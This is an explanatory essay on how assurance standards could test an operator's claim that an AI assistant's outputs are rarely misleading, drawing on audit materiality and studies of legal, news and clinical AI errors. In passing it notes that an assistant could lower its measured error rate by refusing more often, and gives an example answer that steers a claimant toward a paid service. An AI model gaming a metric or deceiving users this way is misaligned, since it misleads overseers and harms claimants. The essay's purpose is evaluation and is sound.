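# How to show that an AI system's outputs are not misleading

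## What assurance requires and why AI outputs are hard to assure

Assurance is work in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence about someone else's claim and reports a conclusion to the people who rely on it. In a financial audit, the best-known kind, a company's managers prepare its accounts, an outside auditor compares them with invoices, bank statements and other records, and investors and lenders read the auditor's opinion. Practitioners also assure sustainability reports, compliance with laws and value for money.

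People now act on answers, summaries and reports written by AI systems. An operator may claim that these outputs are rarely misleading. Content is misleading if it is likely to leave its intended reader with a false belief, whether through false statement, omission, distortion or unjustified confidence. Customers and regulators may reasonably want someone independent to check the operator's claim. This is harder than a financial audit, the obvious model for such a check, because an auditor can compare accounts with records, while for much of what an AI system writes there is no reliable record of the truth.

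### The parts of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, issued it. An invented example helps explain its terms. A benefits-advice assistant gives 200,000 answers a month to people who want to know what state support they can claim. Its operator claims that in October fewer than 1% of answers were materially misleading and fewer than 5% were misleading in any way.

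Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, which is the operator in the invented case, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner does the checking and must be independent of the operator. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, such as officials at a government department that pays for the assistant. The IAASB calls the work an attestation engagement if the operator measures its own error rate and the practitioner then examines it, and a direct engagement if the practitioner measures the rate. In an attestation engagement, the operator needs its own reasonable basis for the figure, and hiring a practitioner does not provide one. For example, an operator that has never reviewed its October answers has no grounds for claiming "fewer than 1%".

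The IAASB separates the subject matter, which is whatever the parties want measured, from the result of measuring it. Here the subject matter is the October answers, and the result is the operator's claim about rates. In the standard, a misstatement is a difference between the claimed result and the one that a proper measurement would give. A single bad answer does not make the operator's claim a misstatement, because the claim allows up to 1,999 materially misleading answers. The practitioner has to find out whether the true number is below 2,000.

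Measurement needs criteria, the stated benchmarks for judging the outputs. Under the standard, suitable criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to leave out nothing that could affect those decisions, reliable (different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results), neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of what people expect do not qualify. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, with different results for the same business. The term "misleading" has the same weakness, because a reviewer who counts only false sentences will report a lower October rate than one who also counts omitted deadlines.

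The remaining parts are evidence, adequate in quantity and quality, and a written report that gives the conclusion and its basis. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must judge whether the subject matter is appropriate, whether the criteria are suitable and available to the users, and whether the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. If any of these conditions is not met and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it.

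### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the operator's figures follow from the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance is a lower level that requires less work. The practitioner might examine fewer answers and rely more on interviews with the operator's staff. The practitioner then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

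Limited assurance ranges from the IAASB's minimum, which is raising users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", to just short of reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same negative wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so each must summarize the procedures performed.

Neither level means "free of error", because practitioners test selectively, the operator's own checks have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Practitioners also use judgement at every stage. The IAASB adds that they cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance, which is easy to forget when statistics are involved. A 95% confidence figure from a sample of answers accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for reviewers misreading the benefit rules.

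Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an operator with a weak definition of "misleading" cannot fix the problem by asking for the cheaper limited assurance engagement.

Much of the practical work of assurance consists of applying materiality, sampling and reperformance, which one invoice can illustrate. Suppose an auditor traces a supplier's invoice for £4,200 to the company's ledger, its running record of transactions, and finds the purchase entered as £2,400.

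An error is material if one could reasonably expect it to change what a reader decides or does. An error of £1,800 would hardly matter to a bank lending to a large manufacturer, but it might matter to someone buying a corner shop.

Sampling means checking some of the invoices and drawing a conclusion about all of them. If the auditor picks the sample fairly, they can use its share of wrong entries to estimate the share for the whole year, with a margin of error.

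In reperformance, the checker independently redoes the work and compares the results. Here the auditor would add up the invoice lines, make the ledger entry from scratch and check whether the bookkeeper got the same figure.

### What is missing for AI outputs

The invoice check works because two people with different interests each recorded the same purchase. The supplier wrote the invoice and the company's bookkeeper wrote the ledger entry, so a mistake by either shows up as a mismatch. An answer from the benefits assistant usually has no second record to compare it with. If a student asks whether she can claim help with rent, the right answer depends on the regulations, the facts she typed in and facts she did not think to mention. To check the assistant's answer, someone has to work out the right one first, which may be as much work as answering the question without the assistant. Expert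 review and other substitutes for a ledger exist, but they introduce errors of their own.

The content is also open-ended. A ledger entry has an amount, a date and an account, and a checker can stop after checking each one. A 300-word answer about housing support might contain a dozen true statements and still mislead because it leaves out the student's application deadline, and the reviewer has no list of required fields to check for such omissions.

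Answers also vary between runs. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a misleading one the next. This is less of a problem for a claim about October if the operator kept its logs, because the 200,000 answers are then fixed text. It is more of a problem for reperformance, since a good answer to the student's question today is no evidence that she got a good one in October. The variation also weakens any inference from October to November.

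An operator can also change the system by swapping the underlying model, rewriting its instructions or updating the documents it draws on, and each change may alter the error rate. A conclusion about the old version may therefore not hold for the one now in use.

Finally, readers rely on the outputs to different degrees. A welfare adviser may treat the assistant's answer as a first draft and look up the rule, while a claimant may act on it immediately, so an omission that is harmless to the adviser can cost the claimant money. Richard Jackson, who leads work on AI in assurance at the accounting firm EY, makes a similar point about whole systems in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, saying that people who use AI to book a vacation and people who use it for heart surgery have very different tolerances for imprecision. In the benefits case, officials read the assurance report, but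 the criteria still have to reflect what would mislead the claimants who read the answers.

### What the accounting profession has said

The North American accounting profession's main statement is *Closing the AI trust gap: The role of the CPA in AI assurance*, which the AICPA (2025), the American accountants' institute, produced with CPA Canada. CPA stands for certified public accountant in the United States and chartered professional accountant in Canada. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the institutes observed that people use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many kinds of service, some from consultancies that may not follow the professional standards that bind CPAs. The institutes reserve "assurance" for engagements like those described above.

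They name a lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles. People want trustworthy AI to be explainable and fair, but without agreed criteria for those terms, each reader will interpret a conclusion differently. The wording closely follows a 2013 IAASB passage about assurance in general, so this is an old problem that AI has made harder. The other major obstacle is that many AI systems change over time, so evidence gathered at one point may not stay relevant.

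The institutes' remedies mostly set out who decides what, but they don't supply any criteria. According to Accounting Today, the responsible party would set the period that the engagement covers, perhaps six months or a year. The responsible party or the party commissioning the work would select the criteria, and the commissioning party would decide whether they suit its purposes. This gives the operator considerable control over its own examination, and even more if it also commissions the work. The IAASB, by contrast, considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the intended users helped choose the criteria. A long period can also hide problems, because a year may span several versions of a system and a good average can mask a month of poor results.

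Both institutes represent accountants who would sell this work, so their optimism about how well the profession is suited to it deserves some skepticism. In *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, CPA Canada's press release for the paper, the organization's Melissa Robertson said that many firms were "still exploring AI assurance as a service".

Assurance products have begun to appear since then. In October 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, to offer a certification covering business risk from AI systems. The scheme is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. AIUC already has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1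 certificates depend on quarterly red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and on an annual review of controls. Repeated testing makes sense for systems that change, but it supports a different claim from the benefits operator's, since a system can hold up against hostile testers and still give ordinary claimants the wrong deadline. When KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its internal tools, the firm's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that it was "evidence of rigor" and did not provide immunity from risks.

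### Whether the audit framework transfers

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) makes the fullest case that the framework for financial audits also applies to AI. Shea Brown, of the algorithm auditing firm BABL AI, argues that the logic of a financial audit depends on the relation between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, rather than on finance. On this view, people who design new rules for independence or for reports on AI are repeating work that accountants did long ago. The existing framework also requires claims to be testable. A practitioner cannot audit "the system is fair", but can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

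Brown's evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Criteria for that were largely absent, so each firm had to construct its own from the text of the law. Brown concludes that the framework worked and that only its contents, such as these criteria, were missing.

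BABL AI had campaigned for the Commission to take this approach, and the record can be read less favourably. The part that went well was closest to ordinary audit work. The auditors were least ready to assess behaviour, which is what a claim about misleading answers concerns. Brown concedes much of this and lists three gaps: criteria for technical claims, guidance on evidence and materiality when outputs vary from run to run, and practitioners who combine assurance training with technical skill.

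Sceptics of the analogy hold that AI systems are dynamic and complex in ways that balance sheets are not. Brown accepts this "as far as it goes" without pursuing it, but the objection is stronger when stated in the standard's own terms. The IAASB requires a subject matter that practitioners can measure consistently against the criteria. If two competent reviewers, working from the same written definition, disagree about a large share of the assistant's answers, then "misleading" fails the test and the practitioner ought to decline. Neither a larger sample nor limited assurance would help. On this view, standard-setters may not be able to fix the shortage of criteria just by writing more of them, because open-ended language may be too hard to grade consistently. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, raised the underlying question in the Journal of Accountancy: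 "What's the definition against which we're testing things?" Danielle Supkis Cheek, of the audit software company Caseware, told the same magazine that her company calls its own product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term.

Auditors give opinions on company accounts even though the accounts contain estimates that no existing record can confirm, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. The lack of a ledger to check AI outputs against therefore does not by itself rule out assurance. Variation in the outputs and changes to the system also matter much less when the claim covers only logged answers from a named version in a past month. The remaining difficulty is that reviewers disagree, which an assurer can measure by giving two of them the same answers and counting how often their judgments differ.

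The count will probably differ by type of content. Written rules determine payment amounts and application deadlines, but reviewers may never agree on whether an answer sounded too confident. Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB allows a practitioner to give assurance on that aspect alone. The benefits operator could therefore seek an opinion on only amounts and deadlines. The report might then have to state that it does not cover the answers as a whole, and the operator would have to avoid advertising the assistant as "independently assured".

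## Stating a claim about misleading content that can be tested

No evidence could refute the claim "our outputs are not misleading". If a practitioner found forty bad answers, the operator could reply that they came from an old version of the system, that a sensible person would have understood them, or that leaving out a deadline is not an error. To rule out these replies, the operator has to specify the system version, the use, the period, the unit to count, the intended reader and the meaning of "misleading" before anyone examines an answer.

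### What the claim has to specify

Suppose the benefits-advice assistant answers written questions about state support on a public website. The operator put version 4.1 into service on 28 September 2026 and, until 3 November, did not change its model, its instructions or the benefit rules it looks up, so every October answer came from the same system. If the operator had replaced the benefit rules on 15 October, a single monthly rate would have averaged two systems, and a separate claim for each would have been better.

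The use is defined by who asks, what they ask about, and which channel they use. The operator's claim covers members of the public who ask whether they qualify for support, how much they would get, and how and when to apply. It excludes test questions from staff. The operator could also exclude a difficult topic such as appeals, provided it states this in the claim. When an engagement covers only part of a subject, the IAASB suggests that the practitioner consider whether that part meets the users' needs, and whether the operator is leaving out more important parts that have worse results.

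The period is 1 to 31 October, by the time at which the assistant sent each answer.

The rate of misleading content can be measured per statement, per answer or per conversation, and the choice can change the reported rate more than tenfold. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, 1.5% of one system's claims were bad, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one bad claim. Its answers averaged about 18 claims. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one in an 18-claim answer would be 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24%. The observed figure is a little lower, partly because bad claims tend to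 cluster in the same answers.

The benefits operator counts answers because claimants act on them. Counting statements would give a more flattering error rate. Counting conversations would let a correction in the fourth reply cancel an error in the first, even though a claimant who stopped reading after the first would miss the correction. Reviewers still need the earlier messages, because they can't judge an answer like "yes, you can" without the question. The operator must also decide whether "I can't help with that" is an answer, because if it is, an assistant can lower its error rate by refusing more often.

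Finally, the intended reader is an adult with no training in benefit rules who reads the whole answer but doesn't open its links. Who writes the questions also matters. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer errors than those written from a citizen's, so a test using experts' questions could understate how often the assistant makes errors for claimants.

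### Kinds of misleading content

Content is misleading if it is likely to leave its reader with a false belief. Misleading content is usually false too, but the two can occur separately. If a typo makes the assistant say that applicants must be over 180 years old, hardly anyone will believe it. True sentences can also add up to a misleading answer, so reviewers cannot rely on checking one sentence at a time.

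*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), offers a useful starting point. It describes five kinds of deficient output from language models: hallucination (fabricated information), omission, distortion of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning, and inconsistency. The guidance is about AI tools that audit firms use in their own audits, where the reader is a trained auditor. An operator can use these categories for advice to the public but has to write its own tests for them.

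Two more kinds of misleading content worth adding are unjustified confidence and true statements chosen to deceive. The FRC treats overconfident assertion as a form of faulty reasoning, but it deserves its own heading because an assistant can reason correctly that an outcome is likely and then present it as certain.

Suppose a tenant asks the assistant whether she can get help with her rent. She moved in three weeks ago, works part time and has £4,000 in savings. Under the rules invented for this example, rent support pays up to £90 a week and less to people with earnings, so she would probably get about £35. People with more than £10,000 in savings can't claim, and tenants must apply within 30 days of moving in.

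| Kind | The assistant's answer | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "You can also claim the £200 New Tenant Grant." | There is no such grant. |
| Omission | "Yes. Apply online with your tenancy agreement and payslips." | She has nine days left to apply and doesn't know it. |
| Distortion | "Rent support is £90 a week." | £90 is the maximum, and her earnings reduce it. |
| Faulty reasoning | "The savings limit is £10,000 and you have £4,000, so you qualify." | Passing the savings test does not settle the other conditions. |
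| Inconsistency | "Apply within 30 days of moving in," then, further down, "you can apply at any time this year." | She may believe the wrong one. |
| Unjustified confidence | "You will get £35 a week." | The benefits office has not yet seen her payslips. |
| True statement chosen to deceive | "Applications sent through our £15 form-filling service arrive the same day." | So do free applications. |

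The kinds overlap. "Rent support is £90 a week" distorts the rule, but it could also be counted as omitting the words "up to". The overlap doesn't affect the overall rate as long as reviewers count each answer once, but it would make separate rates for each kind unreliable. A deficient answer doesn't always mislead, since a tenant who notices two different deadlines in it may phone the office. Some false statements are about the assistant's own work, such as a claim that it checked the current regulations, and reviewers can't catch these by reading the answer alone.

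A reviewer who finds the form-filling answer in a log of October answers can't tell whether someone instructed the assistant to promote the paid service or whether it learned to do so from sales copy in its training data. The tenant may waste £15 either way, so it makes more sense to judge answers by their likely effect than by intent.

### The reasonable reader

US consumer law already works this way. The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived.

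The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception judges the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, and a routine disclaimer may not correct a deceptive message. By that standard, a wrong deadline would still be misleading even if a line at the foot of every answer told claimants to check with their local office.

The policy also limits what counts as misleading. An omission is misleading if the missing information was needed to stop the rest from giving a false impression, but the FTC notes that omitting merely useful information is not always deceptive. An answer about rent support therefore doesn't have to mention every other benefit the tenant might want. A seller also isn't liable for every odd misreading, and the FTC gives the example of the few people who might think that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark.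 But if reasonable people could take a message in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

Whether an interpretation is reasonable depends on the audience. When a cure is marketed to terminally ill people, the FTC judges the claim by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially ready to believe it. Benefit claimants may be ill, short of money or reading in a second language, so a reviewer with a law degree should not use their own interpretation as the standard.

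When an output is sound but its user mistakes its scope or certainty, the FRC classes the problem as misuse. Under a test of likely effect, however, the output itself is misleading if a reasonable claimant would probably make that mistake.

The FTC's method is harder to adopt than its definition because its staff can study one advertisement at length and, where the meaning is unclear, gather evidence of how consumers understood it. Reviewers working through hundreds of answers need rules they can apply in minutes. A practitioner could still show a few dozen October answers to real claimants, ask them what they would do next and by when, and revise the rules where reviewers had wrongly predicted their responses.

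### Testing the criteria

The IAASB generally presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and come from either law or recognized experts who followed a transparent process. This presumption doesn't cover a definition that combines the FRC's list with the FTC's test, since neither body was writing rules for measuring an assistant's error rate. The practitioner therefore has to check the definition against the five characteristics of suitable criteria, each of which is somewhat hard to meet for a term like "misleading".

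The criteria are less relevant if they treat all errors alike. Officials deciding whether to keep paying for the assistant learn little from a count in which a wrong page number on a form matters as much as a wrong deadline. The operator therefore makes one claim about materially misleading answers and another about all misleading answers.

The operator can make the criteria more complete by writing a checklist for each common type of question. For rent support, the list would include the maximum payment, the effect of earnings, the savings limit and the deadline. Reviewers can then check every answer for the same omissions, although they may miss one that isn't on the list.

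Reliability, or consistency between practitioners, is probably the hardest to achieve. One reviewer may read "you should get about £35 a week" as a fair estimate, while another reads it as a promise. The operator could adopt a mechanical rule, such as counting as misleading any answer that states the result of an undecided claim without qualification. Reviewers would agree more often but lose some accuracy, because they would pass "you will almost certainly get £35" however weak the grounds for it.

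The criteria may not be neutral, because the operator benefits from a low count of misleading content and has many ways to get one. It could count statements instead of answers, treat refusals as sound answers or give credit for disclaimers. The IAASB considers it desirable for the users or the party commissioning the work to acknowledge that specially developed criteria suit the users' purposes. The department could give this acknowledgement before anyone draws a sample.

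Understandable criteria produce results that users can follow. An official who reads "fewer than 1% materially misleading" may take it to mean that 99% of answers were correct and complete, which is a stronger claim. The IAASB rules out purpose-made criteria that lead to a misleading report, so an operator's claim could fail this test even if it is literally accurate.

### The "hallucination-free" legal research tools

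In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate US legal research were selling new RAG tools. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. A Stanford-led study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), tested both companies' tools.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. They asked each tool every question between March and May 2024 and graded the responses by hand.

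Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete. The companies had used the word more loosely. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked its tool, Lexis+ AI, about the opinions of a fictional judge, it cited a real case by someone else. They point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be "hallucination-free" in this sense. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a real citation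 is not enough, because the authority must support the claim for the relevant place and date.

Even the researchers' definition is narrower than "misleading". They graded a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true, so they left many omissions uncounted, though they did count some serious ones. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down.

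Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database. The equal 17% rates are misleading because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions and Lexis+ AI to only 18%. Excluding incomplete responses, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more room for error.

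To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 responses using only the written definitions and gave the same label to 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. This is respectable for legal work and high enough to show that grading errors alone don't explain why a third of Westlaw's answers were flagged. It would be too low for the benefits operator, because disagreement over one answer in seven could easily obscure a rate of 1%.

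The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI draws only on its how-to guides and was never meant for research into cases and statutes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote in the preprint that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first release, but Thomson Reuters wrote that it provided access in the days before publication, once it had seen the paper. When the researchers tested the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

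Thomson Reuters then cited internal tests that put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The Stanford figure was 42%. Both could be right, because customers may mostly ask easier questions than the researchers, who included many designed to expose known weaknesses, and because the Stanford figure also counts refusals and missing citations against the tool. There would have been much less to argue about if the claim had specified the use and the definition of accuracy. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company had also asked for benchmarks and definitions to be set in partnership with the industry. That could make tests more realistic, but it would also give the companies being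 tested a say in what counts as failure.

### What newer tests find

The Stanford rates apply to the products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. None of the newer tests described here repeats the same questions on the same products.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the benefits example. The researchers put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws to two tools that compare the law across all the states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. The Westlaw and LexisNexis scores may be too low, because the official answers had gaps and the researchers corrected for them only when scoring a third tool, which some of them had helped to build. That tool scored 92% with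 the correction.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark from October 2025, reports more favourable results and compares AI tools with lawyers. It has 200 US legal research questions and counts a response as accurate only if it contains no incorrect elements. Alexi, one of the companies tested, reported that its tool scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent, so the benchmark cannot update the Stanford results.

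Rates of invented citations are easier to compare over time because the definition is narrow. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers looked up every case that successive OpenAI models cited in legal documents. The rate did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented 6.57% of its citations, more than a model from August 2024. Such mistakes still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts include only known cases, and an error rate can't be calculated from them without the number of AI-assisted filings.

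The newer tests also differ on which questions are hard. The 2024 tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, while Das and colleagues found such questions especially likely to produce hallucinations. The Stanford researchers counted a refusal as correct on those questions if the tool said it had found no relevant sources, which may explain part of the difference.

### The two claims in full

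The benefits operator can now write claims that a practitioner could test:

> **Claim 1.** Fewer than 1% of the answers that version 4.1 of the assistant gave to the public on the operator's website in October 2026 were materially misleading. **Claim 2.** Fewer than 5% of the same answers were misleading in any way.

The operator publishes its definitions with the claims. An answer is one complete reply to a question about eligibility, amounts or how and when to apply, read together with the earlier messages in the conversation. Refusals and requests for more information do not count as answers and are not among the month's 200,000. An answer is misleading if, taken as a whole, it is likely to leave a reasonable claimant who has no training in benefit rules believing something false about state support or how to claim it. Reviewers ignore standard disclaimers and do not consider intent. They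 use the published checklists to identify omissions. To judge whether a misleading answer is material, they ask what the claimant could reasonably be expected to do differently because of it.

Evidence could now prove the operator wrong, and one claim can fail without the other. For example, with 1,500 serious errors and 11,000 minor ones, Claim 1 would be true but Claim 2 would be false, because it fails at 10,000 misleading answers of any kind.

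## Deciding how much error matters

If the operator chose its limits of 1% and 5% only because they are round numbers, it can't explain to an official why up to 1,999 materially misleading answers a month would be acceptable. Auditors handle this kind of question using the concept of materiality, but they developed it for sums of money, so parts of it need adapting.

### What auditors mean by material

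The IAASB's *ISA 320* (2010) is the international auditing standard on materiality, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) is the UK version. A misstatement or omission is material if, alone or combined with others, it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". The auditor doesn't have to show that anyone acted on the error.

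Auditors think about users as a group and may assume that they know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable diligence and accept that some figures are estimates. Officials reading a report on the benefits assistant roughly fit this description, but claimants do not. The practitioner therefore has to apply the test twice, thinking of claimants when grading an answer and of officials when judging the tolerable rate. That rate is the highest share of misleading answers at which officials would still accept the claim, and it depends on what would change their decision to keep paying for the assistant.

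Auditors often start from a percentage, such as the FRC's examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a not-for-profit body. These resemble the operator's figures only by coincidence. A percentage of profit measures how much money is misstated, while a percentage of answers counts every bad answer equally, whether it costs a claimant a bus fare or a year's rent support.

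### Why a percentage is not enough

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considers a company whose errors together overstated its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor had called the errors immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff accepted a percentage as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, conceals an unlawful transaction or helps managers earn a bonus. The bulletin is staff guidance rather than a rule, but SEC officials were still stressing the non-numerical factors around its 25th anniversary, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

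Several of these factors apply to the benefits operator. Suppose it reports 1,900 materially misleading answers when the true number is 2,050. The error is only 0.075% of the month's answers, but it makes a false claim of staying below 1% look true. The error would matter even more if the operator's contract paid a bonus for meeting that threshold.

The SEC staff also warned against assuming that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial, because managers who misstate a figure on purpose presumably think readers will care about it. Reviewers ignore intent when they grade the assistant's answers. But if the practitioner learns that the operator told the assistant to promote the operator's own £15 form-filling service, officials would probably want to know, even if the instruction affected only 0.3% of answers.

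The accounting literature that the staff cited also allows larger deviations in figures that are hard to estimate. On that principle, a reviewer could accept "about £35 a week" for an award that turns out to be £38, but should not accept "31 days" for a 30-day deadline.

The IAASB's standard for assurance on sustainability reports covers text as well as figures. National bodies have adopted it, for example in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), and it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It does not cover AI answers, but much of its guidance on materiality is useful for them. Practitioners set numerical thresholds for quantities. For narrative, they consider what could make a passage materially wrong, including how many people the matter affects, how badly, and whether the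 tone or level of detail is misleading. Assessing the assistant requires both methods, because reviewers judge each answer as narrative and the practitioner then counts the bad ones.

Materiality under ISSA 5000 depends on what users need to know, so it is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. The operator therefore can't justify a tolerable error rate of 2% by buying limited assurance, which is cheaper. But tolerance can vary by topic. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gives the example of deaths at a mine, where a percentage threshold may make no sense because users would probably consider a single death material.

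### How the dividing line changes the result

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which shows how much the error rate depends on what graders count as an error. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to provoke mistakes. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use their journalism where possible. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers, including some to extra local questions. The published percentages cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

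The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. For accuracy, "some" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant" meant errors that could. This is close to the auditors' test but doesn't mention decisions. An error could mislead readers without changing what they do, as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death.

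The EBU reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Its published counts also give rates for single criteria:

| Criterion | Significant issues only | Any issue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, apart from direct quotes | 17% | 48% |
| Context | 14% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 56% |
| Any criterion | 45% | 81% |

Adding errors in direct quotes raises the 17% to 20%, the EBU's headline figure for inaccuracy. Someone could therefore report a failure rate of 17% or 81% for these answers without misstating the data.

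The choice of criterion changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because its sources were often missing or wrong. But on accuracy, not counting quotes, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues, at 14%, and ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says in its full title that the assistants do so "45% of the time". That overstates the result, because the journalists who graded the answers also recorded a significant issue when an accurate answer had no direct source. Under the benefits operator's criteria, such an answer would not be misleading. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, since they worry about losing readers to AI assistants. Their project teams rechecked every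 significant issue the journalists recorded, but this kind of check is better at removing mistaken criticisms than at finding missed errors.

The study's answers date from May and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The share of BBC results with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the two rounds used somewhat different questions and methods. When the EBU published the study, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

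### Grading errors by consequence

One way to grade errors is by whether they could change what the reader does. In a medical study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), an error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers had GPT-4, which is now long out of date, write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly to compare different instructions to the model. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

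Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, meaning content the transcript did not support, and 84 of these were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%), but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the errors that could affect a patient's care.

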